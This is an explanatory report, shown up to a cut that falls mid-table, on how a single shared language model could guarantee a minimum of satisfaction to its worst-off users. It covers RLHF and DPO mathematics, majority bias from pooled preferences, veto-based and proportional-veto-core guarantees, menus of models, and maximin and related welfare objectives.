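# Minimum guarantees for the worst-off users of a single AI model

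## One model for many users, and what a minimum guarantee would mean

A minimum guarantee for a shared AI model is a level of satisfaction that every user or group of users receives, whatever the others prefer. It becomes an issue because developers usually release one language model to everybody, and users disagree about what a good answer is. OpenAI alone had more than a billion active users by July 2026, according to BNN Bloomberg's *OpenAI says has more than 1 billion active users* (2026). *Hidden Consensus* (2026) cites PRISM, a dataset in which the preferences of 1,500 people from 75 countries were subjective and depended on context. Even the trained annotators whom developers pay to judge responses often disagree. *On the Algorithmic Bias of Aligning Large Language Models with RLHF* (Xiao, Li and colleagues, 2024) cites disagreement rates of 23% and 37% from two earlier training projects.

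*Distributional Preference Learning* (Siththaranjan, Laidlaw and Hadfield-Menell, 2023) describes a hypothetical company that trains a college-admissions assistant on feedback from its customers. Most of them come from high-income families and would rather read about things other than the Pell Grant, a US aid programme for low-income students, so the trained assistant mentions the grant less. Most users gain a little, but the low-income students who rely on the assistant to find out how they could afford college lose a great deal.

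### How preference training works

Training on human preferences starts with a model that has already learned from examples to follow instructions, called the reference model and written π₀. For a prompt x, it gives each possible response y a probability π₀(y | x). Any rule that assigns probabilities this way is called a policy. Preference training turns π₀ into a new policy π whose responses people like better.

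The standard method is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), whose steps Rafailov, Sharma and colleagues (2023), in *Direct Preference Optimization*, set out in full. The reference model produces two responses to the same prompt, and an annotator picks the better one. Developers then assume that the annotator's choices follow the Bradley–Terry model:

P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂)), where σ(z) = 1 / (1 + e^(−z))

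Here r(x, y) is the utility of response y, a number representing how much the annotator values it. Two responses with equal utility each win half the time. A response wins 73% of the time if its utility is one unit higher than the other's, and 88% of the time if it is two units higher.

Nobody observes r directly, so developers train a second network, the reward model, to estimate it. Its training minimizes the loss

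L(r) = −E[log σ(r(x, y₁) − r(x, y₂))]

where E is the average over the recorded comparisons and y₁ is the response that the annotator chose. The loss is low when the reward model gives high probability to the choices people actually made. In the last step, reinforcement learning adjusts the policy to maximize

E[r(x, y)] − β · KL(π ‖ π₀)

The second term is a penalty for drifting away from the reference model. KL stands for the Kullback–Leibler divergence, the average of log(π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)) over responses drawn from π, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Without it the policy could wander off to strange responses on which the reward model is unreliable. The best policy under this objective has an exact form:

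π(y | x) = π₀(y | x) · exp(r(x, y) / β) / Z(x)

The formula multiplies each response's reference probability by a factor that grows exponentially with the response's reward. Z(x) only rescales the results so that they add up to one.

Rafailov and colleagues noticed that this last formula also works backwards. Solved for r, it expresses the reward through the policy, plus a term in Z(x) that is the same for both responses and drops out of their difference. Putting the result into the reward model's loss gives direct preference optimization (DPO), which minimizes

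L(π) = −E[log σ(β log(π(y₁ | x) / π₀(y₁ | x)) − β log(π(y₂ | x) / π₀(y₂ | x)))]

A developer who uses DPO trains the policy on the comparisons directly, with no separate reward model and no reinforcement learning.

### Why pooled data favours the majority

None of these formulas contains the annotator. As Wojtowicz, Doshi-Velez and colleagues (2026), in *Algorithmic Impact Reveals the Hidden Social Choice Structure of Alignment*, describe the standard practice for frontier models, developers pool everyone's comparisons and train on the pool. Chakraborty, Qiu and colleagues (2024), in *MaxMin-RLHF*, work out what follows. Suppose group g supplies a share w(g) of the comparisons and prefers y₁ to y₂ with probability P_g. In the pooled data y₁ then wins with frequency

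P(y₁ beats y₂ | x) = Σ w(g) · P_g(y₁ beats y₂ | x)

summed over the groups. The reward model's loss reaches its minimum when the fitted probability equals this population-weighted average.

Suppose a majority of 80% picks y₁ nine times in ten, and a minority of 20% picks y₂ nine times in ten. The average preference for y₁, weighted by group size, is 0.8 × 0.9 + 0.2 × 0.1 = 0.74. The policy step then magnifies the majority's advantage. If the reference model gives both responses equal probability, the trained model's odds of y₁ against y₂ are the pooled odds, 0.74 to 0.26, raised to the power 1/β. At β = 1, 0.5 and 0.1, the values Xiao and colleagues used in their experiments, the majority's response would take 74%, 89% and more than 99.99% of the probability that the two responses share. They also point out that with no penalty, a 51% to 49% split among annotators is enough to make the model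 give the majority's response every time.

The reference model can make this worse. Its probabilities multiply the reward factor, so a response that π₀ almost never produces stays rare even if the reward model is perfect. Xiao and colleagues drew pairs of responses from Llama-2-7B, an open model, and found that the reference model very often put nearly all the probability on one of the two. They use the term "preference collapse" for the extreme case, in which minority preferences almost disappear from the output.

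Chakraborty and colleagues ran a test on film reviews in which most simulated annotators wanted positive sentiment and a minority wanted brevity. The trained model wrote very positive text but did not favor brevity. The researchers also prove a lower bound on how far a single reward model falls short for a group with distinct preferences.

With more than two responses the outcome need not be the majority's favourite. A mixture of several Bradley–Terry models is in general not itself a Bradley–Terry model, so the fitted rewards are a compromise. Siththaranjan and colleagues prove that, with unlimited data and randomly chosen pairs, they rank responses by Borda count, the average probability that a response beats an alternative. Shirali, Nasr-Esfahany and colleagues (2025), in *Direct Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences*, show the same for DPO and illustrate it with three equally common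 types of user who want a summary:

| Utility of each summary | Short | Medium | Long |
|---|---|---|---|
| Type A | 0 | 1 | 4 |
| Type B | 4 | 1 | 0 |
| Type C | 0 | 1 | 0 |

The medium summary wins 50.3% of its comparisons with the other two, while the short and long summaries each win 49.8%. Pooled training therefore ranks medium first, even though its average utility is 1 and theirs is 1.33. Shirali and colleagues consider this a defect and call it mediocrity promotion. Someone concerned with the worst-off might prefer medium, since it is the only length that gives no user zero utility. But this result is accidental, because no step in pooled training identifies the least satisfied user, and changing how often each response appears in the data can change the ranking.

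### Two meanings of "a single model"

Serving everyone with one model can mean either of two arrangements, and the prospects for a minimum guarantee are much better under one than the other.

In one arrangement, the model is a lottery over responses, with the same fixed probabilities for every user who sends the prompt. The groups therefore compete over which response the model gives. Because the probabilities add up to one, raising the minority's favourite from 0% to 30% lowers the combined probability of the other responses by 30 percentage points.

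The other arrangement is a group-conditioned policy, a single set of model weights that takes the user's group as input and can answer each group differently. Ramesh, Hu and colleagues (2024), in *Group Robust Preference Optimization in Reward-free RLHF*, build one by adding the group, as a label or a description, to the prompt. The exact solution given above applies to each prompt separately, so once the prompt includes the group, improving the answer for one group does not worsen it for another. Ramesh and colleagues show that the ordinary optimum is then also optimal for the worst-off group. The groups still compete for data and model capacity, because a small group supplies few comparisons and the same weights produce every group's answers.

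*RLHF from Heterogeneous Feedback via Personalization and Preference Aggregation* (Park, Liu and colleagues, 2024) treats the two arrangements as separate problems. Personalization means learning several reward models. Each is closer to the people it describes but noisier, because it is fitted to less data. Aggregation means combining people's preferences into one.

Researchers disagree about whether developers should personalize a model's answers or keep a common policy for all users. *Large Language Models Should Learn Personalized Rather Than Aggregated Human Preferences* (2026) argues that averaging preferences treats disagreement as noise, and that the result may be fundamentally unsuitable for users who consistently differ from the majority. Shirali and colleagues defend a common policy because a deployed model often cannot identify which type of user it is serving, and because a broadly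 accepted notion of truth or safety may matter more than individual taste on some questions. Personalized answers make a high minimum much easier to reach when people want different styles or information, but they don't help when the user's group is unknown or when everyone should get the same answer.

### Three yardsticks

A guarantee also needs a unit, and comparisons alone can't supply the obvious one, absolute utility. A guarantee in absolute utility would require that no group's average r fall below some number. But if we add 5 to the utility that one group attaches to every response, the Bradley–Terry model's predictions don't change, because it uses only differences, while the group that looked worst off may now look best off. Shirali and colleagues generalize this. Under weak technical assumptions, only weighted sums of the groups' utilities rank the responses in the same way for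 every set of utilities that fits the data. Maximin, which makes the least satisfied group as satisfied as possible, is not a weighted sum, so it needs information that comparisons alone do not contain.

It is also hard to put different people's utilities on a common scale. Alamdari, Ebadian and Procaccia note in *Policy Aggregation* (2024) that doubling one person's utilities can change which policy has the highest total, even though that person still ranks the policies the same way. The Bradley–Terry model provides a scale of sorts, because people who choose more consistently get larger utility gaps, but they don't necessarily care more about the outcome. *Response Time Enhances Alignment with Heterogeneous Preferences* (2026) tries to measure the strength of preferences from how long annotators take to choose.

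A group's regret is the gap between the utility it gets and the best that a model could have achieved for that group alone. The "alignment gap" of Chakraborty and colleagues is regret with the KL penalty included in both terms. Adding 5 to all of a group's utilities raises both terms equally, so the arbitrary starting point of the utility scale doesn't affect regret. Regret still depends on the size of the scale's units, since doubling the utilities doubles the regret.

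Using the percentile of a response removes both problems. The percentile is the share of the reference model's responses to the same prompt that the user likes less than this one. It stays the same under any change to the utilities that preserves their order. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (Matrenok, Moalla and Gulcehre, 2025) uses this quantity as a training reward and shows that, when ties are negligible, the percentiles of the reference model's own responses are spread evenly between 0 and 1. The reference model therefore gives every user an average percentile of one half, however unusual their taste.

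Percentiles connect directly to the win rate, the most common measure of a trained model. Draw y from the trained policy π and z from π₀. The percentile of y is the probability that the user likes y better than z. Averaging over y gives

expected percentile of π = P(the user prefers y to z) = the user's win rate for π against π₀

Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2024) state this identity in *InfAlign*, counting a tie as half a win. It holds for one user with a stable ranking. A published win rate usually combines many judges' choices, and it can be high even when the win rate within one group is below 50%. Random errors in people's choices also pull a measured win rate towards 50%.

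Zhang and Ranganath (2025), in *Preference learning made easy*, argue that win rate, up to an increasing transformation of the preference probabilities, is the only evaluation based solely on comparison data. That is a strong reason to prefer percentiles for a guarantee. However, a percentile does not measure how much a user cares, so a move from the 40th to the 60th may matter little to one person and a great deal to another. It also depends on the reference model. If responses from π₀ rarely mention the Pell Grant, even a response at the 90th percentile for a low-income student may leave it out.

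The choice of measure can change which of two models ranks higher. In the summaries example, we can compare a model that always writes the medium summary with one that picks short or long at random with equal probability. We assume that the reference model produces the three lengths equally often, and we count ties as half.

| Worst result for any type | Always medium | Short or long by coin flip |
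|---|---|---|
| Lowest expected utility | 1 | 0 |
| Largest regret | 3 | 2 |
| Lowest expected percentile | 50% | 33% |

Utility and percentile favour the medium summary, because the coin flip never gives type C the length it likes. Regret favours the coin flip, because type C can lose only one unit, while types A and B each lose three when the summary is always medium.

### What a guarantee may cover

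Methods that protect the worst-off users can guarantee very different things. Some guarantees concern the training loss. Ramesh and colleagues, for example, minimize the highest DPO loss of any group, which measures how well the policy's implied rewards predict that group's recorded choices. This loss doesn't measure satisfaction, since a group that picks between responses at random has an expected loss of at least log 2, about 0.69, even if its members are delighted with every response. A guarantee about reward model scores is closer to what users care about, but it holds for their true utility only as far as the reward model is accurate.

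A model's responses also vary by chance, and most of the formulas above average over them. Guaranteeing a user's average is much weaker than guaranteeing every response. A policy that gives a user the best and the worst response equally often has a respectable average, but half of its responses are as bad as possible.

Wojtowicz and colleagues define a person's welfare as an average over all the prompts the model receives in use, so the college assistant could make up for not mentioning the Pell Grant by giving excellent advice on essays. Averaging makes a high minimum easier to reach, since each group can get the answers it prefers on the prompts it cares about most, but it allows a serious failure on any particular prompt.

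A guarantee may protect groups or individuals. The group probability P_g is an average over the group's members, so a minority within the group can still fare badly, just as the group could under a population-wide average. Wojtowicz and colleagues show how to set limits on harm for individuals as well as for groups. Protecting individuals is harder because each person supplies very little data.

The central question is whether training, or decoding (the procedure that picks a response from the model's probabilities), can guarantee every user or group a minimum utility or percentile, or a maximum regret. The answer may differ between a common lottery and a group-conditioned policy, and it must include how much average satisfaction the other users lose.

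## How high a minimum any single response can guarantee

The strictest kind of common policy gives every user the same response to a prompt. The developer has to promise each user a minimum before knowing what any of them want, which could be anything. The highest minimum the developer can promise depends on the number of users and the number of responses the model could give.

### Choosing one response from a list

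Bogomolnaia, Holzman and Moulin (2021), in *Worst Case in Voting and Bargaining*, study the problem for n voters and p options. They define a voter's guarantee as the result that the voter can secure even if everyone else acts against them. When the outcome has to be a single option, the best way to provide a guarantee is to hand out vetoes. If each voter may strike out d options, the voters together remove at most nd, so something is left as long as nd is less than p. The largest d that satisfies this is

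d = ⌊(p − 1) / n⌋

where the brackets mean rounding down. A voter who strikes out their d least favourite options gets the (d + 1)-th worst or better. With three users and 100 candidate responses, d is 33, and everyone gets at least their 34th worst.

No procedure can guarantee every voter better than their (d + 1)-th worst option. It would have to avoid the bottom d + 1 options on every voter's list. The lists have n(d + 1) such places in total, which is at least p, so the voters' preferences may put every option in somebody's bottom d + 1. If n is at least p, as when a thousand users share three draft answers, then d is zero and every option can be somebody's worst, so no procedure can guarantee every user better than their worst option.

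### Sharing out the percentiles

A language model can write far more than 100 responses to most prompts, so percentiles of the reference model's responses are a more natural measure than counts. Each user vetoes every response below their own t-th percentile. If ties are negligible and no single response has a noticeable share of the probability, one user's veto removes a share t of the reference model's probability, and n users together remove at most nt. When t is less than 1/n, some responses remain, and all of them are at or above every user's t-th percentile.

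No single response can guarantee n users more than the 1/n quantile of the reference model's responses, as each user ranks them. If those responses are split into n blocks of equal probability, each user could have a different least favorite block, liking everything in it less than everything outside it. Any response the model gives lies in one of the blocks, and the user who dislikes that block ranks it no higher than the 1/n quantile. Two users can therefore count on roughly the median, ten users on the 10th percentile, and a thousand users on the 0.1th percentile.

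A group whose members all rank the responses in the same way counts as one user here, however large it is. The promises don't have to be equal. If a developer promises percentile t₁ to the first group, t₂ to the second and so on, the vetoes remove at most t₁ + t₂ + … of the probability. The developer can always keep these promises if they add up to less than 1. If they add up to more than 1, the argument with the blocks gives preferences under which some group gets less than it was promised. At exactly 1, the vetoes may use up all the probability. A response still survives if the responses form a closed and bounded space on which preferences vary continuously, but in general none may. In practice the developer can lower one promise slightly to bring the total below 1.

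With three groups, a developer could guarantee each group the 33rd percentile, or could set the guarantees by group size, at the 59th, 30th and 10th percentiles. The equal split gives the highest minimum, while the split by size gives larger groups more protection.

These limits are for the worst case of disagreement between groups. If all the groups dislike the same factual errors, their vetoes overlap, and the remaining responses can be much better for everyone than the guaranteed minimum. Two groups with identical tastes can both get their favourite response.

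When there are so many users that a guarantee of 1/n is negligible, a developer can still guarantee something to most of them. Suppose each user accepts any response at or above their own 10th percentile of the reference model's responses. A randomly drawn response is then acceptable to 90% of users on average, so at least one response must be acceptable to 90% or more. *The Proportional Veto Principle for Approval Ballots* (Halpern, Procaccia and Suksompong, 2025) analyses guarantees of this kind for elections in which people approve or disapprove each candidate. If every member of a group approves at least a share s of the candidates, and the group makes up more than 1 − s of the voters, a suitable rule ensures that at least one member approves the winner. The paper proves that no rule can lower the 1 − s threshold, and it constructs a single scoring rule that achieves it for every s. However,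 the developer's guarantee gives the remaining tenth of users nothing, and they may be the same people on every prompt.

### What lotteries add

A model that samples its responses can spread the disappointment over time. Bogomolnaia and colleagues describe three ways for three people to choose among six outcomes with the help of chance:

- In the uniform procedure, any participant can force a random draw from all six outcomes.
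- In the veto procedure, each person strikes out one outcome and chance picks one of the rest. The worst case for you is that the other two strike out your two favourites.
- In the random-dictator procedure, each person names a favourite, and chance picks one of the three. If two people name the same outcome, the draw also includes an arbitrary third one, and if all three agree, they get what they named. The worst case for you is a draw between your favourite and your two least favourite outcomes.

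The table shows the probabilities each procedure guarantees and the expected percentile they imply if the six outcomes are equally common and ties count as half.

| Procedure | Worst | 2nd worst | 3rd worst | 3rd best | 2nd best | Best | Expected percentile |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Uniform | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 1/6 | 50% |
| Veto | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 42% |
| Random dictator | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 42% |

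Bogomolnaia and colleagues prove that for each of the three guarantees, no other guarantee is at least as good for every possible attitude to risk. The same is true of a mixture of the uniform guarantee with one of the other two. But an even mixture of the veto and random dictator guarantees is worse than the uniform guarantee. They recommend vetoes for choices such as an expensive infrastructure project or a job for life, and random dictatorship for dividing time between activities. A chatbot answering thousands of harmless questions is more like dividing time between activities, but a single piece of medical advice is more like choosing an infrastructure project.

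Sampling from the reference model is the continuous version of the uniform draw, and it gives every user an expected percentile of 50%. No lottery can guarantee everyone more than that. Suppose two groups rank all responses in exactly opposite orders. A response at the 80th percentile for one group is at the 20th for the other, and the two percentiles add up to 100% for any response. Their averages under any lottery also add up to 100%, so at least one group has an expected percentile of 50% or less.

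When users' tastes are unknown, no common policy can guarantee them a higher expected percentile than an untrained reference model already does. Training can lift every group's expected percentile above one half only if the groups agree about something. Most people prefer a correct and readable answer to a garbled one, so there is usually a lot to gain, but how much depends on the actual users.

A user whose expected percentile is one half can still get terrible answers. One in ten responses from the reference model falls in the user's own bottom tenth, so somebody who asks 20 questions a day gets about two of these. For two groups with opposed preferences, a coin flip between their favourite responses gives the same average percentile as the response that each ranks at its median, but the coin flip always gives one group a terrible answer. Randomizing cannot raise the minimum that every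 response guarantees to every user, because the 1/n limit applies to each possible response separately.

It's possible to combine the two kinds of protection. Let each of n users veto a share t of the reference model's responses, with t below 1/n, and sample from the rest. In the worst case for one user, the others veto that user's favourites, and the expected percentile is still at least

1/2 − (n − 2) · t / 2

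With two users, the second term is zero, so the floor does not lower the guaranteed average. With ten users, a floor at the 5th percentile lowers it from 50% to 30%.

### The proportional veto core

Equal vetoes treat a group of three people in the same way as a group of three million. In 1981 Hervé Moulin proposed a principle that ties the power to veto to the size of the group. Ianovski and Kondratev (2020), in *Computing the proportional veto core*, illustrate the problem with 100 people and three options. Sixty people rank them a, b, c, and forty rank them b, c, a. A majority vote selects a, the worst option for the forty. Under Moulin's principle, a coalition T of |T| voters out of n, choosing among m options, may veto

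v(T) = ⌈m · |T| / n⌉ − 1

options, where these brackets mean rounding up. Both the sixty and the forty have one veto. The forty remove a, the sixty remove c, and b is left. Ianovski and Kondratev do not think that b is right in every setting, since a president whom 60% of the public opposes would get little done. But if the options are times for a meeting, most people can probably attend b, while a would leave the hall half empty.

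More generally, a coalition blocks an option c if there is a set B of options that all its members prefer to c, and the coalition has enough vetoes to remove everything outside B. The options that no coalition blocks form the proportional veto core. Moulin proved that the core always contains at least one option. *Where Should Society Draw the Line?* (Dong, Kraiczy and colleagues, 2026) points out that he also proved that giving coalitions a larger share of the vetoes than their share of the voters would sometimes leave nothing to choose.

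*Proportional Representation for Almost-Solid Coalitions and the Proportional Veto Core for Rankings* (Micha and Kizilkaya, 2026) gives an equivalent definition that makes the effect of divisions within a group easier to see. A coalition blocks c if c and all the options that at least one member ranks below it make up a smaller share of all options than the coalition does of all users. For example, each member of a coalition containing 30% of users might rank c in their bottom fifth. If they all have the same bottom fifth, the options counted are at most 20% of the total, so the coalition can block c. If their bottom fifths differ, the options counted can easily exceed 30% of the total, and the coalition loses its veto even though each member ranks c just as low.

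A ranking also doesn't show which options a person finds acceptable. Halpern and colleagues give an example with four options and three voters, who approve {b, c}, {b, d} and {c, d}, so nobody approves a. If each voter puts a in third place, their last choices are d, c and b. The three vetoes remove those options, and the core selects a. Dong and colleagues address this with a modified core in which a minority's power to block an option depends on how many voters approve it. A percentile floor has the same weakness as the ordinary core, because a response can meet the floor for everyone without being acceptable to anyone.

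### Finding a core response by sampling

Nobody can list every response that a language model might write. Chooi, Gölz and colleagues (2026), in *Finding Common Ground in a Sea of Alternatives*, therefore define a core for text that a program samples from some distribution, such as a reference model. Write μ(S) for the probability that a sampled response belongs to the set S. A coalition T blocks a response a if all its members prefer everything in S to a, and

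μ(S) > 1 − |T| / n + ε

The responses that no coalition blocks form the ε-proportional veto core, where the small number ε makes blocking slightly harder. If a group makes up 30% of the users and its members all have the same ranking, every response in this core is at or above the group's 30th percentile, less ε. The minimum for other united groups is likewise proportional to their size. Without ε, the core can be empty. For example, if there are infinitely many responses and everyone prefers each one to the one before it, then for any response there is another that everyone prefers.

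Chooi and colleagues prove that the core is never empty when ε is positive with an imaginary vote. The n users take turns removing the responses they like least from what is left, each removing (1 − ε)/n of the total probability. A share ε remains at the end. Suppose a coalition T could block one of the remaining responses, a, using a set S. Because a remains, the members of T removed only responses they like no better than a, and none of those are in S. Together they removed at least |T|/n − ε of the probability. But for T to block a, everything outside S must add up to less than |T|/n − ε. The members of T could not have removed that much, so no coalition can block a.

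It follows that at least a share ε of all sampled responses are in the core. With ε = 0.1, 30 samples contain a core response with 95% probability. Finding out which one it is takes more work. The algorithm draws

τ = (8 / ε²) · log((32 / (ε²δ)) · log(32 / (ε²δ)))

responses, where δ is the acceptable chance of failure. It then repeatedly picks a user at random, asks for that user's least favourite among the remaining responses, and deletes it. The last response left is in the ε-core with probability at least 1 − δ. The proof works because the random users and responses represent the population well enough that any coalition able to block the winner would very probably show up in the sample too.

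The number of questions does not depend on the number of users, even though the rule protects every possible coalition. But for ε = 0.1 and δ = 0.05, the formula requires about 10,800 responses and as many questions, and the first users would each have to find the worst of more than 10,000 responses. If users compare only two responses at a time, finding each least favourite by going through the list takes about 58 million comparisons in total. At this scale a developer would have to use reward models instead of people, and the guarantee would be only as good as the models' predictions.

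No algorithm can avoid the growth with 1/ε². Suppose two responses divide the users exactly in half, and a reference model produces one of them more often by a margin of order ε. Only the more common response is then in the core. Telling which one is more common is like detecting a slightly biased coin, which takes on the order of 1/ε² tosses. Chooi and colleagues prove a matching bound for the number of questions to users with an example in which the users, instead of the model's outputs, are split slightly unevenly between the responses.

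In practice, much smaller samples may be enough. Chooi and colleagues tested several voting rules on six political topics, with 100 simulated voters and 100 statements in each election. A language model, gpt-5-mini, simulated each voter from a description of a fictional person and wrote that voter's statement. The researchers gave each rule only 20 voters and 20 statements. They then scored the chosen statement by its critical ε, the smallest ε at which no coalition among all 100 voters can block it, with zero being the best score.

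| Rule | Critical ε, abortion | Critical ε, average of six topics |
|---|---|---|
| Veto by consumption | 0.0008 | 0.0005 |
| Borda count | 0.0075 | 0.0026 |
| Schulze | 0.0108 | 0.0047 |
| Instant runoff | 0.0203 | 0.0128 |
| Plurality | 0.0865 | 0.0337 |
| Random statement | 0.0609 | 0.0180 |

Veto by consumption is a rule by Ianovski and Kondratev in which all voters wear down their least favourite option at the same speed until one option is left. The Schulze rule compares options by majority vote in head-to-head contests. Google DeepMind's Habermas machine, which drafts statements to help groups find common ground, uses the Schulze rule to choose among drafts. The Schulze rule did better than a random choice on every topic, but its average score was about ten times that of the veto rule (lower is better). Plurality, which counts only first choices, did worse than a random statement on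 all six topics. A statement can get the most first choices even if many other voters strongly dislike it.

The researchers also had a GPT model write a common-ground statement. This worked fairly well with the mixed population. When all the voters were conservative and the topic was abortion, the critical ε was 0.28 without information about the voters and 0.11 with their descriptions, compared with 0.001 for the veto rule. A compromise written by a model can therefore be a poor substitute for asking the people concerned. But the voters were also simulated, so the experiment is better evidence about the voting rules than about what real people would accept.

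The guarantee also depends on the distribution the responses are drawn from. Chooi and colleagues imagine a model that writes a neutral summary 99% of the time and otherwise insults a minority. A minority of a few percent can block the insults because they make up only 1% of responses. If the model insulted them in half of its responses, the same minority, without allies, could block only the worst few percent of responses, so most of the insults would remain possible.

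### Guarantees for whole policies

Alamdari and colleagues apply the same ideas to systems that take a series of actions. They describe a policy by how often it takes each action in each situation. All possible policies form a polytope, a shape with flat sides in many dimensions, and a user's expected reward is a weighted sum of a policy's coordinates. A policy's percentile for a user is the share of the polytope's volume containing policies the user doesn't prefer to it. To find a policy in the proportional veto core, each of the n users in turn removes the policies they like least, amounting to about 1/n of the volume.

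For percentiles they prove something stronger. Some policy always reaches at least the 1/e percentile, about the 37th, for every user, no matter how many users there are. The policy at the polytope's centre of mass will do. A theorem by Grünbaum says that any flat cut through the centre of mass leaves at least 1/e of the volume on each side, and for each user the policies no better than the central one make up one side of such a cut. With ℓ combinations of situation and action, the exact figure is

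((ℓ − 1) / ℓ)^(ℓ − 1)

which falls towards 1/e as ℓ grows. It is also the best possible. Imagine ten users in a single situation with ten actions, each of whom objects to a different action. Every policy takes some action at least 10% of the time, and the user who objects to this action places the policy no higher than the 39th percentile.

Ten users who share a single response are guaranteed only the 10th percentile. A policy can guarantee the 37th because it can mix actions and users judge it by its average, so the higher guarantee doesn't rule out a bad individual response. It also compares the policy with much weaker alternatives. A policy drawn uniformly from a language model's polytope would pick its words almost at random, so being better than 37% of such policies is no achievement. A percentile relative to a competent reference model is far more informative.

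The central policy does not depend on users' preferences, so Alamdari and colleagues also search for the policy that maximizes the lowest percentile any user gets. For a candidate percentile q, they compute the reward each user needs to reach it, then use a linear program to check whether one policy can give every user at least the reward they need. They find the largest feasible q by binary search.

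They tested this on a simulated inspector who can visit one of five warehouses at a time. The users cared about different warehouses and expressed their losses on different scales. The table compares four rules by the Gini index and Nash welfare. The Gini index is zero when everyone does equally well. Nash welfare here is the geometric mean of the users' rewards, each rescaled to run from 0 to 1.

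| Rule | Gini, 5 users | Nash welfare, 5 users | Gini, 10 users | Nash welfare, 10 users |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highest total reward | 0.44 | 0.05 | 0.20 | 0.57 |
| Highest minimum reward | 0.29 | 0.22 | 0.21 | 0.47 |
| Borda count | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.10 | 0.68 |
| Highest minimum percentile | 0.02 | 0.54 | 0.06 | 0.65 |

The first scenario had five users who each cared about one warehouse, and the second had ten users who each cared about a random selection of warehouses. Maximizing the total reward almost ignored one user. Maximizing the minimum reward (maximin) still gave unequal results because it compared rewards on different scales. Percentiles avoid this problem, and with ten users they gave the most equal outcome, with slightly lower Nash welfare than the Borda count.

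### A menu instead of one model

The limits change dramatically if each user can choose from a small menu. Draw k responses at random from the reference model. The chance that all of them fall below a given user's t-th percentile is tᵏ, so the chance that this happens to at least one of n users is no more than n · tᵏ. If this number is less than 1, some menu contains a response at or above the t-th percentile for every user. The guaranteed percentile therefore rises from about 1/n to at least about

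n^(−1/k)

For 100 users with unrelated tastes, one response guarantees only the 1st percentile, but a menu of five responses guarantees almost the 40th. A menu of 30 gives each of a billion users something at or above their median. Users have to recognize the option that suits them, however. Few people would read 30 answers to every question, but choosing once among several models is less work.

Haghtalab, Procaccia and colleagues (2026), in *Pluralistic Leaderboards*, treat the top k models of a public ranking as such a menu. LMArena, a website where people compare answers from two unnamed models, ranks models by fitting one Bradley–Terry model to everyone's choices. Suppose that 60% of users rank six models a, b, c, d, e, f, and the other 40% rank them in the opposite order. The top three are then a, b and c, which the 40% rank last. Replacing c with f would give everyone their favourite.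 But Haghtalab and colleagues construct a second population that produces the same pooled comparisons and in which every user's favourite is already among a, b and c. No method that uses only the pooled comparisons can distinguish the two populations, so their algorithm collects several comparisons from each user.

Their criterion is local stability. A menu of k models is locally stable if, for every model outside it, at most 1/k of users prefer that model to everything on the menu. The algorithm builds the menu in rounds, each focused on users whom the earlier choices served badly. Haghtalab and colleagues prove that at most about 16/k of users will prefer any one outside model to everything on the menu, which guarantees nothing for menus of 16 or fewer. The algorithm did much better than this bound in simulations based on LMArena data, with 20 models and users whose tastes varied around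 the rankings for 20 kinds of prompt. The Bradley–Terry ranking violated local stability for menus of four and five models when users' tastes stayed close to those rankings, while both of the new ranking methods satisfied it at every size. Local stability protects sizeable groups but not every individual, since even a stable menu of five can leave up to a fifth of users preferring the same missing model.

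Menus only help when people can ignore the options they don't choose. Aziz, Guo and Lederer (2026), in *Veto Proportionality in Multiwinner Voting with Ranked Preferences*, contrast a buffet, where a dish you dislike does you no harm, with a department that adopts ten binding rules for supervising its PhD students. Everyone has to follow all ten rules, so keeping out rules that a group strongly opposes matters more than including one that each group likes. The paper extends the proportional veto core to such bundles and proves that a bundle satisfying it always exists. A choice of writing styles for a chatbot is like the buffet. But if the models on offer differ in whether they will help one user harass another, the target can be harmed by a model that someone else chose.

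## Maximin and other objectives that protect the worst-off

Guarantees built on vetoes hold whatever users want, so they must allow for the worst possible disagreement. A developer who has estimated each group's utilities can often promise more, but must first decide which policy counts as best when no policy is best for everyone. Maximin is the best-known rule that puts the worst-off first. It resembles a principle of justice by the philosopher John Rawls, but Rawls's principle is about distributing different things, and not all the arguments for it apply to a language model.

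### Rawls's difference principle

In *A Theory of Justice*, Rawls (1999) imagines people choosing principles for their society from behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing what place they will have in it. He argues that they would give first priority to equal basic liberties, then to fair equality of opportunity, and then to the difference principle. The difference principle allows social and economic inequalities only if they bring the greatest expected benefit to the least advantaged. For example, entrepreneurs may have better prospects than unskilled workers only if reducing the gap would leave the workers worse off.

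These benefits are primary goods, which Rawls defines as things a rational person wants whatever else they want. They include rights, liberties, opportunities, income and wealth. Since the other principles settle liberties and opportunities, the difference principle mainly governs income, wealth and positions of authority. It applies to a society's main institutions, such as its economic system. The least advantaged are defined by a typical social position, not by how happy they are.

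Rawls deliberately leaves satisfaction out of his measure of how well off people are. Two people with the same rights and income count as equally well off even if one has expensive tastes and is miserable, because he assumes people can adjust their aims to their situation.

Maximin for a language model usually means raising the lowest preference satisfaction, which differs from Rawls's goal of helping the least advantaged. A user who gets a longer summary than they like is not disadvantaged in Rawls's sense. The hypothetical college-admissions assistant comes closer to his concern, since a low-income student who never hears of the Pell Grant may lose an education and later income. But even there, a Rawlsian developer would measure how many of these students can afford college, not how much they like the answers.

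It is also unclear whether the principle applies to a company's product. *Reconstructing AI Ethics Principles* describes a dispute about which institutions belong to the "basic structure" that Rawls's principles govern. Some philosophers include only institutions with legal power to coerce people, which excludes private corporations. Others judge by how profound an institution's influence is.

### The objectives on one example

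Suppose a majority of 80% and a minority of 20% send the same prompt, and the model can give three responses:

| Utility | Majority (80%) | Minority (20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Response A | 1 | 0 |
| Response B | 0.6 | 0.6 |
| Response C | 0 | 1 |

For now we assume that the two groups' utilities are on a common scale. The model may mix the responses in any proportion but uses the same lottery for everyone, and we ignore the penalty for drifting from the reference model. Write u_g(π) for the average utility that policy π gives group g, and w(g) for the group's share of users. Ordinary training on a perfect average of the utilities would maximize the mean, Σ w(g) · u_g(π). The main alternatives are:

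- **Maximin** maximizes the lowest u_g(π).
- **Leximin** does the same, then breaks ties by the second-lowest utility, then the third-lowest, and so on.
- **Nash welfare** is the product of all the u_g(π). The population-weighted version first raises each group's utility to the power w(g).
- **Minimax regret** minimizes the largest regret of any group.
- **A minimum threshold** requires u_g(π) ≥ t for every group and maximizes the mean among the policies that comply.

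| Objective | Policy | Majority | Minority | Mean |
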